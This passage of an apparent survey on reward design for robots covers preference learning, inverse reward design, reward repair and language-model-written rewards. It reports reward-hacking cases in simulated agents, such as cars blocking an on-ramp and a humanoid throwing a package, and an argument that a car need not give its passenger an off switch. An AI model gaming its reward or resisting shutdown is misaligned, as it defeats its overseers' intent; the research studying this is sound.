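information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the robot already knew the person's reward

If the robot asks the person to compare 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, the first term is 1 bit. The second is also close to 1 bit because the person would be guessing, so the gain is almost zero. If the robot instead offers two clearly different speeds, and the person would choose according to their real preference 90 per cent of the time, the second term falls to 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits. The robot can subtract a penalty for the person's time from the gain, and stop asking once no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

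Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

In these experiments, the reward was a weighted sum of a few known features. The benefit is less certain when the reward is a neural network. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than picking clips at random. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that asking about uncertain pairs helped a four-legged robot learn to walk but made no difference on two simpler tasks.

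The person also has to wait while the computer chooses each question. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reduces the wait by choosing several questions at once. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls comparisons very inefficient by themselves and first uses demonstrations to narrow down the candidate reward functions.

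### Reusing old experience

PEBBLE reduces the number of questions by learning more from the robot's practice. Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that discard experience soon after using it, partly because these work better with a reward that keeps changing. Algorithms that store all their experience and learn from it repeatedly need much less practice. However, the reward stored with each step comes from the reward model in use at the time.

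PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. For example, early in training the reward model might give 0.8 to a step in which the robot slid forward on its belly. After 200 more answers, the updated model might give the same step 0.1. An algorithm that still learned from the 0.8 would keep reinforcing the slide.

PEBBLE also has the robot explore before anyone compares clips of its movements. An untrained robot only twitches, so a person can hardly judge which of two clips is closer to walking. While exploring, the robot earns reward for reaching states far from those already in its memory, so the first clips show a variety of movements.

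With 1,400 answers on each of three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method, with at least as many answers, did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. In both cases, a script gave the answers by calculating which clip had the higher true reward.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel then answered the comparison questions themselves. They taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, although both groups judged the result by eye. They also found that a simulated two-legged walker could get the maximum score on its benchmark's hand-written reward while walking on one leg. They used 200 answers to train it to use both legs. Comparisons helped here because the people watching noticed a fault that the formula did not penalize.

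### Simulated raters and real ones

Scripted answers are fast, free and repeatable, and they let researchers measure how closely the learned reward matches the true one. But if the script scores clips with the benchmark's handcrafted reward, the experiment can only show that a method recovers a reward somebody has already written. The script also makes no errors from fatigue, and it can detect differences of 0.2 metres per second that no person would see.

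The practice is still common. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) took the answers for their main results from an expert policy, which chose clips containing actions it would probably have taken. They trained this expert with ordinary reinforcement learning, so its choices also derive from a written reward.

PAWS addresses a weakness in how comparisons assign credit. An answer about a clip constrains only the clip's total reward. If a three-step clip totals 3, its steps could be worth 1, 1 and 1, or 5, −1 and −1, and both would fit the answers equally well. A policy that learns from the values of single steps may therefore learn from arbitrary numbers. PAWS instead gives every action in a clip the same weight, based on the clip's total. With 500 answers per task, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time on average across ten simulated arm tasks, compared with 63 to 67 per cent for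 versions that used single steps. The drawback is that a clumsy action in a good clip gets as much weight as the rest.

Taranovic and colleagues checked their results with ten people from outside the team, who each compared 50 pairs for two of the tasks. PAWS beat copying the recorded behaviour by about 12 percentage points on both. The same version of PAWS gained 13 and 17 points when the expert policy gave the answers, so human answers were only somewhat less useful. On the door-opening task, three of the five other preference methods did worse with human answers than copying did.

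Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, note that standard studies rely on synthetic answers. They used human judgements instead, for three simulated tasks. For one of these, landing a spacecraft on a pad, one researcher compared 148 pairs of clips, and the team fitted a reward function's eight weights to the answers.

| How the eight weights were set | Landings on the pad |
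|---|---|
| Practitioners tuning by hand | 20% |
| Practitioners tuning by hand, with a score for agreement with the comparisons | 63% |
| Fitted to 148 comparisons with the usual loss | 50% |
| Fitted to 148 comparisons with the researchers' own loss | 70% |
| The benchmark's default reward | 100% |

The first two rows come from only 11 practitioners, and results within each group varied widely. Still, fitting weights to at most a few hours of judgements did as well as skilled people tuning with help, but fell well short of a reward that the benchmark's designers had refined. The second row also suggests that comparisons can help correct a written reward instead of replacing it.

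On the other two tasks, policies trained on rewards learned from human ratings scored far lower than policies trained on the default reward. For a one-legged hopper, the learned reward led to a return of about 1,010, compared with 2,540 for the default. The test favours the default reward because returns were measured with that same reward. The paper also includes experiments in a racing game, but the labels for fast driving there came from lap times.

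Real participants don't always express their own preferences either. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), people compared robot trajectories, and the researchers ran the resulting rewards on physical robots. The researchers told participants that crossing grass might use more energy, which defined a correct reward in advance. This made accuracy measurable, but the study tested how well people can convey a preference they had been given.

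### One quality at a time

The strongest recent results from learning human preferences on a physical robot are in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). They argue that "Which run is better overall?" is often a bad question. When a robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate, one run may use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and another may use the spatula but drop the toast. A person comparing the two has to choose one, and the answer doesn't record why.

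Their raters instead name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or care, and pick a winner for each. A single reward model takes the video and the name of a quality, and returns a score for that quality. Its training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each of the raters' choices separately. The policy then trains on recorded runs with all the scores as extra inputs, and the operator sets those inputs to high scores when the robot is working. Physical Intelligence's RECAP uses its "good" label in a similar way, but it has only one label instead of a score for each quality.

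Torne and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm that put a cube in a bowl, folded shorts, served toast and laid a table. Across 20 test runs per task, their method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. The other methods included overall comparisons and a version of RECAP's approach. Policies trained on success alone put the plates in the right places but often dropped them.

For the toast task, the raters compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers under 41 different names, or about five answers per pair. Each answer took about half as long as an overall comparison, because the rater had already watched the clips. Five answers therefore took roughly two and a half times as long as one overall comparison. The criteria also changed as the robot improved. For the shorts, raters first noted whether each fold happened, and later looked for wrinkles.

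Comparing qualities separately can also let a policy combine them in ways the recordings do not show. In one simulated task, the recordings showed fast placements on a left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy learned to place the part quickly on the right peg, while a policy trained on overall comparisons did not. On another simulated task, the advantage over the same number of overall comparisons was small (84 per cent success against 79) and within the margin of error. Three of the researchers also helped collect the preferences for the real robot, so outside raters might do less well.

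### Rankings, ratings and corrections

Some other kinds of feedback carry more information than a single comparison. Ranking four clips, for example, orders all six pairs. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model turns an instruction into several candidate behaviours for a four-legged robot, and the user ranks them. Because the candidates start close to what the user asked for, fewer rankings are needed. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) also learns from rankings, and measures both how good the final behaviour is and how users experience the teaching.

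Ratings produce comparisons even faster, since a person who rates 100 clips has implicitly compared 4,950 pairs, minus any ties. Muslimani and colleagues obtained thousands of pairs per person this way for two of their tasks. However, one person may rate a clip "slow" that another would rate "medium". Corrections, such as the interventions that Luo and colleagues used, show the robot what to do instead, but the person has to be able to control the robot.

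### Cost, careless answers and disagreement

Human comparisons are cheap to collect for a simulated robot. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for a video game took about five hours, or $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing cost $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon save little money.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on assistive robots for people with paralysis, argues that even carefully chosen comparisons demand too much of users with motor impairments who have to teach their own robots. Its method lets these users describe what they want in ordinary language.

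Raters also make mistakes. The plain Bradley–Terry model treats an error as almost impossible when one clip is far better, so one slip can distort the reward. Christiano and colleagues assume instead that 10 per cent of answers are random. The predicted chance of a wrong answer then never falls below 5 per cent, and no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss. Muslimani and colleagues go further with a loss that levels off:

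loss = 1 − tanh(α × (return of the preferred clip − return of the other))

Suppose the model scores the rejected clip 5 higher than the chosen one. The usual loss then corrects this gap at 99 per cent of its maximum strength. With α at 1, the new loss corrects it at less than 0.1 per cent, so the person's answer has almost no effect. In the limit of large α, random errors provably don't change the best reward, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The risk is that a correct answer also has almost no effect where the model is badly wrong. On the human data, the new loss did better on average in all three tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

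Some inconsistencies are not mistakes. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gives the example of a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles people. No weighted sum of speed and silence can express this, though a neural network that takes both as inputs can. But no reward function can fit a true cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because R(A) would have to be greater than itself.

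Disagreement between people causes a similar problem when researchers pool their answers. If 60 per cent of users want a fast robot and 40 per cent a slow one, a robot that maximises the pooled reward always moves fast, and the 40 per cent never get what they want. Learning a separate reward for each person avoids this but leaves few answers to learn each reward from. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which groups users with similar preferences and learns one reward per group. Pooling answers within each group reduces the effect of individual errors, and the robot needs only a handful of policies. With the method of Torne and colleagues, a user can instead ask the same trained policy for more speed or more care.

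## The case for treating a written reward as evidence

A designer usually tests a written reward in a handful of situations and revises it until the robot behaves well in them. The robot later maximises the same formula in other situations, including ones the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should instead treat the formula as an observation about what the designer wants. The formula is good evidence of what the designer wants in situations like those they had in mind, and the robot should stay uncertain about the rest.

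On this view, engineers keep writing rewards because even a flawed one is informative. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that nobody can operate the motors of a seven-jointed arm directly. People instead demonstrate a motion by giving a controller waypoints to follow, which amounts to a simple reward that changes over time.

### From the written reward to the intended one

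Singh and colleagues' reward design problem starts from a known measure of success and looks for the best reward to train on. Inverse reward design runs the other way. It starts from the reward somebody wrote and the setting they wrote it for, and asks which true rewards would have made that a good choice. The central assumption is that designers are more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training setting does well by the true reward:

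P(written reward | w) = exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a list of candidate true weights, and φ lists the average feature totals (steps taken, squares of grass crossed) of a robot that optimises the written reward in training. Their product w·φ is the true return of that behaviour. The number β expresses how reliable the designer is, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate, where P(w) is its probability beforehand:

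P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Suppose a delivery robot trains on a map of dirt and grass. One route to the target takes 12 steps on dirt, and a shortcut takes 8 steps, 4 of them on grass. The designer could write a reward that ignores grass, which would send the robot along the shortcut, but she writes one that penalises grass, which sends it along the dirt route.

| Candidate true reward | Long route | Short cut | Chance that she penalises grass (β = 1) |
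|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, −2 per square of grass | −12 | −16 | 98% |
| −1 per step, grass ignored | −12 | −8 | 2% |

If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 98 per cent. For a less reliable designer, with β at 0.25, the probability would be 73 per cent.

Each candidate can be split into three versions that give −10, 0 or +10 for a square of lava. The training map has no lava, so neither route crosses any, and the designer would make the same choice under all three versions. Their probabilities therefore stay equal, and the lack of a lava penalty in the written reward is no evidence that lava is harmless.

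On a new map, a direct route of 8 steps crosses two squares of lava, and a detour on dirt takes 14 steps. The direct route is worth −28, −8 or +12, depending on the lava weight, and the detour is always worth −14. A robot that maximised the average reward would drive through the lava, because the direct route averages −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner, which draws a sample of likely rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case result. The direct route's worst case is −28, so the planner takes the detour.

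A worst-case planner needs a reference point for rewards, because adding a constant to a feature can otherwise change its choice. The researchers tried several and got the best results by measuring rewards against the robot's average behaviour in training. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also much safer, because a sampled reward then has to penalize only one kind of dangerous terrain, not every kind along the route.

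### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared how many runs entered lava with the risk-averse robot and with one that took the written reward literally.

In the first version, the robot could detect lava, but the designer had not considered it. In the second, the robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every square in training. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the risk-averse robot headed for squares that both sensors classified as the target.

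Two harder versions had no lava detector. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the type of terrain. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples, scored +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the other, they trained a classifier to name the terrain and assigned the same scores to its labels.

The risk-averse robot did substantially better than the literal one, and it avoided lava reliably when its features identified the terrain directly. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label at least one square of lava as a target. No human designer took part; the researchers drew the written rewards at random in the simple versions and fixed the scores themselves in the harder ones. The experiment shows that the inference works when its assumption about designers holds,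 but it doesn't test whether engineers fit that assumption.

### One hidden reward behind many kinds of evidence

If a written reward is evidence, a robot can combine it with everything else people do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where every option corresponds to some behaviour of the robot:

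| What the person does | Options they chose from | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two runs | The two runs | The runs themselves |
| Demonstrates the task | Every run they could have shown | The runs themselves |
| Pushes the arm aside | Every push they could have given | The planned motion, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
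| Writes a reward | Every reward they could have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |

The probability of a choice is the exponential of β times the true reward of its behaviour, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. When the options are two runs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the off-switch case, suppose β is 1 and the robot's plan is worth 3 more than stopping under one candidate reward and 3 less under another. The person would switch the robot off 5 per cent of the time if the first candidate were true and 95 per cent if the second were. One press therefore multiplies the odds of the second candidate against the first by about 20.

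If the pieces of evidence are independent given the true reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind of feedback to request next. In simulations by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, demonstrations were the most informative at the start and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Palan and colleagues use them in that order.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had already modelled the person as someone who knows the robot is learning. In their game, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In one example, the human first makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

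Suppose θ is 0.49. A human expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, or 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

The researchers also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. The robot behaved better when it learned from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations, even though its algorithm assumed the demonstrator was an expert. A designer may similarly exaggerate a penalty to make sure it has an effect, and a robot that took the penalty's weight literally would then be too cautious.

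### Looking for situations where a reward fails

Designers normally discover a reward's mistakes when the robot happens to run into them. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the uncertainty left by inverse reward design to find such situations during development:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the current training environments.
2. The computer updates the probability of each candidate true reward.
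3. It examines a sample of new environments and proposes the one where the designer's next reward should remove the most uncertainty.
4. The designer watches the robot there and revises the reward, and the process returns to step 2.

They tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features. With simulated designers, the proposed roads led to better rewards than random roads or the most crowded ones. One proposed road had only two other vehicles, and the car crashed on it.

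He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. They checked the resulting behaviour for seven kinds of violation, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Rewards designed with the tool caused the fewest violations on new roads. On some of the proposed roads, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without committing any of the seven violations, but the experts still rated its behaviour as bad. A search for violations alone would not have found those roads.

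Other tools let the user explain what went wrong. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), the user marks bad stretches of behaviour and says which feature or action was to blame. The computer generates similar examples by keeping the blamed part and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from them to predict the user's complaints, and its output changes the reward in the next round of training.

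One test uses a small grid where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. The learner scores highest by turning on the spot forever. Simulated users objected to four turns in a row, and the method corrected this fault, as well as faults in a driving task and a stock-ordering task. The user did not have to know in advance that the reward lacked a penalty for turning.

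### Keeping the written reward and learning a correction

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also keep the written reward, but add a learned correction g instead of calculating probabilities for many candidates:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction g starts at zero. In each round, the computer trains a policy on the current reward, and a person compares that policy's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an older controller. These comparisons target behaviour that the current reward overrates. The computer then refits g to all the comparisons so far, using the ordinary preference-learning loss plus two extra terms.

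The first extra term keeps g small for both runs when the written reward already ranked the pair correctly. The second applies to pairs that it ranked wrongly. Suppose the written reward gives 10 to a run that the person rejected and 7 to the run that they preferred. Raising the 7 or lowering the 10 would fit the person's preference equally well. The second term favours lowering the 10, because raising the 7 would reward the reference policy's mistakes. Both terms fade over the rounds, so later answers can outweigh them.

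The researchers tested the method on four simulated problems known for reward hacking. In one, a reward for average traffic speed leads a fleet of automated cars to block an on-ramp so that other cars can't merge. The others involve insulin doses, pandemic lockdowns and watering tomatoes on a grid. After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than any alternative on three of the problems and tied with learning a reward from scratch on the traffic problem. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative on all four, even with a random reference policy.

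A script gave the answers using the true reward, and none of the problems involves a robot's body. Cao and colleagues (2025) had learned a similar correction for robot manipulation, but without a reference policy or the extra terms. Their version generally did worse in these tests, where the written reward led to very bad behaviour. Training for much longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the insulin policy worse too.

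### Missing candidates, computing time and caution

Inverse reward design can only find the true reward if it is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of the three colours matches what the designer wants, but the method would still assign the candidates probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two candidates, equally likely at first, and the written reward has a chance of 2 in 10,000 under one and 1 in 100,000 under the other. The first ends up with a probability of 95 per cent, although both explain the evidence badly. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can go on making mistakes indefinitely, however much it observes.

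Designers can reduce this problem by adding a feature when they notice one is missing. The method from He and Dragan then recalculates the probabilities from all the rewards written so far.

The model of the designer can also be wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that inverse reward design assumes the written reward already works nearly perfectly in training. That assumption is even weaker if experts write rewards as rough hints to the learning algorithm. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces some errors to designers' false beliefs about the robot, and its method chooses questions to uncover what the designers originally intended. Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

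The probabilities also require a lot of computation, because Z(w) depends on what the robot would do under every reward the designer could have written. He and Dragan's tool has to plan a route for each candidate reward in each candidate environment. With 100 of each, that is 10,000 planning problems per question. The tool can solve them in parallel for a simple simulated car, but a walking robot that needed 20 minutes of training for each would need 139 days of training in total. He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

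Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can approximate Z(w) by treating the robot's training behaviour as β expert demonstrations and running maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For the cooperative game, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact method that reduces the complexity by an exponential factor. Learning a single correction avoids the calculation but gives the robot no measure of how uncertain it should be in a new situation.

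Finally, a robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its owner would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect the solution is for the robot to ask its designer, and the dissertation works out when it should do so.

Suppose an action has a 75 per cent chance of being worth 40 and a 25 per cent chance of being worth −60. Acting at once is worth 15 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and waits for a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 30 on average. If the person judges correctly only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 12 and the robot does better to act at once. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an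 off switch.

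## The case for letting foundation models write or judge rewards

Writing a reward, demonstrating a task and comparing clips all take a person's time for each new task. Foundation models have learned something about most household and factory tasks from the code, text and images they were trained on, and their supporters want to use that knowledge in one of two ways. A language model can write the reward function as code, which a robot then trains on in simulation. Alternatively, a model that can interpret video can watch the robot and give the reward itself.

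### Reward code from a language model

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an early system, Language to Rewards (2023), in which the language model only fills in the parameters of a reward, and a controller works out in real time which motion maximizes it. Engineers still had to define the reward terms.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, let the model write the whole formula. They gave GPT-4 a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. The code tells the model which quantities it can use, such as the positions of the fingertips. Eureka then runs a loop:

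1. The language model writes a batch of candidate reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. The computer scores every policy on the task measure and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. The language model receives a summary of how each term in that reward changed during training, and writes a new batch of revisions.

Here a language model replaces the engineer in the reward-tuning loop. The process closely follows the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, because it uses the task measure F to select the reward.

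*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from an actual run, in which a simulated arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards from the same description. All eight ran without errors, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of tests and the worst in none, so a designer who had asked for only one reward might have got the best or the worst. Eureka kept the best reward and sent the model a record of that reward's terms, which included reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred.

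The record of each reward term matters because a success rate alone doesn't show what to change. If the reaching term climbs during training while the pressing term stays at zero, the arm is getting to the button without pushing it. The model can then raise the weight on pressing or change how the reward measures it.

### Eureka's results and its successors

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They ran it five times per task, with five rounds of 16 candidate rewards in each run, for a total of 400 rewards per task. Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of the benchmarks' expert designers on 24 tasks. The experts had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings suited their rewards, but Eureka also had one because it chose its rewards using the same task measure that decided the comparison.

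Revising the rewards contributed to the result, since two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 candidates written in a single round. Most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the experts' rewards, especially on hard tasks. Ma and colleagues suspect that human rewards are further from the best possible on those tasks. If so, automated search could partly address Orsula and colleagues' worry that engineers steer robots towards preconceived solutions.

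A reward that works in simulation can still fail on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 that was trained with a Eureka reward. The language model had no instructions about safety, and training did not vary the simulated physics. On the real robot, the policy's forward speed was 0.0 metres per second. A follow-up, DrEureka, instructs the language model to write a reward for stable, smooth motion. It then measures how far each physical property, such as friction, can change before the policy fails, and the language model uses those limits to choose how much to vary the simulation. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), policies trained this way walked in the real world without further training.

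Other successors changed how the search works. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the rewards tried so far in a tree and return to promising branches, including ones that scored badly at first. Their system can revise a reward by changing its structure, changing its weights, borrowing terms from the best rewards, reasoning about the revisions that led to it, or writing something deliberately different. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, argue that rewriting a whole reward each time loses good terms, so they keep a pool of terms and build each reward as a weighted sum. The weights depend partly on the language model's assessment of each term and partly on how closely the term correlated with the robot's performance. If a round goes badly, the system restores the previous pool. They report gains of 25.2 per cent in locomotion and 6.6 per cent in manipulation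 over earlier methods.

### Using video in place of the task measure

Eureka needs a task measure that a computer can calculate, and the search can exploit whatever the measure leaves out. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a goal. Eureka found a reward that got the package to the goal, but the robot threw it there instead of pushing it.

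Their system, RDA, uses a vision-language model to evaluate rewards from video of the robot. The model first splits the instruction into subtasks, seven for the package. Once the policies are trained, the model scores every subtask from 0 to 1 across several runs of each policy and describes what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model then revises the list of subtasks and the code.

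In one round, the humanoid leaned its chest against the box and pushed. The model scored the hand-placement subtask 0.5, with a note that the robot wasn't using both hands properly. It then revised the reward function to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact readings. If the left hand's reading is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, the robot now gets no reward for moving the box, however fast the box moves.

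Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. They used a separate model, GPT-4.1, to rate how well the final policies' observed behavior followed the instruction, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
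| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | 52% |
| The benchmark's dense reward | 0.68 | 74% | 0.16 to 0.25 | 5 to 8% |

The last row gives ranges because the paper's chart and text give different results for the benchmark reward on the humanoid tasks. Both automated methods did far better than either result.

On the humanoid tasks, RDA was rated higher than Eureka for following instructions, but Eureka succeeded more often. The ratings came from a language model, which favors RDA because it chose its rewards using another language model's ratings. The hand-written rewards were also at a disadvantage because HumanoidBench's designers wrote them before the instructions existed. The benchmark has no written instructions, so the researchers wrote their own.

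Still, the video analysis accounted for most of the improvement. On two representative tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 55 to 83 per cent. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 100 per cent. Subtasks can also interfere with each other. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

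### Six methods on equal terms

Each of these systems beat its predecessors in its designers' own experiments, but those experiments used different tasks, language models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, reran six of the systems under matched conditions with a framework called BIRD. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and the tests covered 21 simulated tasks from four benchmarks. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search. The sixth, CARD, tries only one candidate per round and used about a tenth as much training.

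REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four benchmarks, and RDA beat it on the fourth, HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently outperformed another, so RF-Agent's tree search had no reliable advantage over Eureka's simpler method of keeping the best reward. BIRD did not include MLREF. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than its small training budget would suggest.

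All the methods gained less from each additional round. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. They also measured how far each reward was from the benchmark's own, using a distance that ignores harmless differences such as potential-based shaping. Across the 40 combinations of ten arm tasks and four methods, this distance shrank significantly over five rounds in only 1 and grew in 10. A reward's distance from the benchmark's was almost unrelated to how well its policy performed. The search seems to find other rewards that work, as Ma and colleagues had observed with Eureka.

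The researchers next switched 30 design choices on and off in three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- taking the policy from the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward, instead of the last one
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation

The other 26 showed no clear benefit. They included giving the model tips on reward engineering and showing it the environment's source code, which Eureka had treated as central.

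The researchers then tried 24 variations of RDA on four arm tasks to find a better combination. The result, ERA-U, makes five changes. The language model describes its design before writing code. The judge gives a continuous score and receives numerical readings from the simulator along with the video. Training keeps the policy from the point where it performed best, and a new reward replaces the old one only if it scores higher. A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal instead of the judge's rating.

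ERA-S came first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and the order stayed the same when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development. This is fairly strong evidence that much of the extra structure in this field's methods isn't needed, at least with a current language model. The researchers did not vary the model, so their results don't show whether a weaker one would benefit more from that structure.

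Automated search takes a lot of compute. A single search on a HumanoidBench task took about 24 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor. Tuning by hand also requires training runs, but an engineer seldom trains 40 policies before checking the results of one.

### What people thought of the winners

Two of BIRD's authors then watched 257 clips of the trained policies and rated each on whether the robot did the task and whether it did so naturally. These automated searches produced the nine high-scoring but unnatural humanoids described earlier and the care robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. No method, including the new ERA-S and ERA-U, was consistently both successful and natural on the humanoid and care tasks.

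The study used only two raters, who knew its purpose but not which method had produced each clip. Their scores correlated less on naturalness (0.54) than on whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). Their judgement on the humanoids was so lopsided that a larger panel would probably agree. More raters could change the results for the arm tasks, where the two were often unsure of their naturalness scores.

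The clips also revealed a second problem, which affects any judge that works from video. The human raters' completion scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's on simple arm tasks but only 0.36 on the care tasks, because a viewer often can't tell whether the tool is touching the patient, let alone how hard. Claude Opus 5, the judge for RDA and ERA-U, was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On good ones, its ratings were off by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. Its guidance is therefore least reliable when a search has to choose between good policies.

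BIRD predicts that stronger search will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the search also selects for naturalness. RDA points to one remedy, which is to include in the instruction how a task should be done and have the judge check it. That works for a requirement like "with both hands", which a camera can see, but it would not have protected the patient's arm without a force reading.

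### Models that give the reward themselves

Reward code needs numbers, such as the distance between a gripper and a mug, that are often unavailable outside a simulator. A robotic reward model takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a score. Liang and colleagues sort 114 such methods into five families according to the question that the output answers.

| Family | Question | Example | What it returns |
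|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or about to fail? | SAFE | A running failure score, with an alarm above a threshold |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | ProcVLM | A list of the remaining actions, then a number from 0 to 1 |
| Relative judgement | Which is better? | Robo-Dopamine | A number from −1 to 1 for the change between two moments |
| Temporal value | How well is it going from here? | RynnValue | The seconds left until completion |
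| Hybrid | Several of these at once | VLAC | The change in progress, and whether the task is done |

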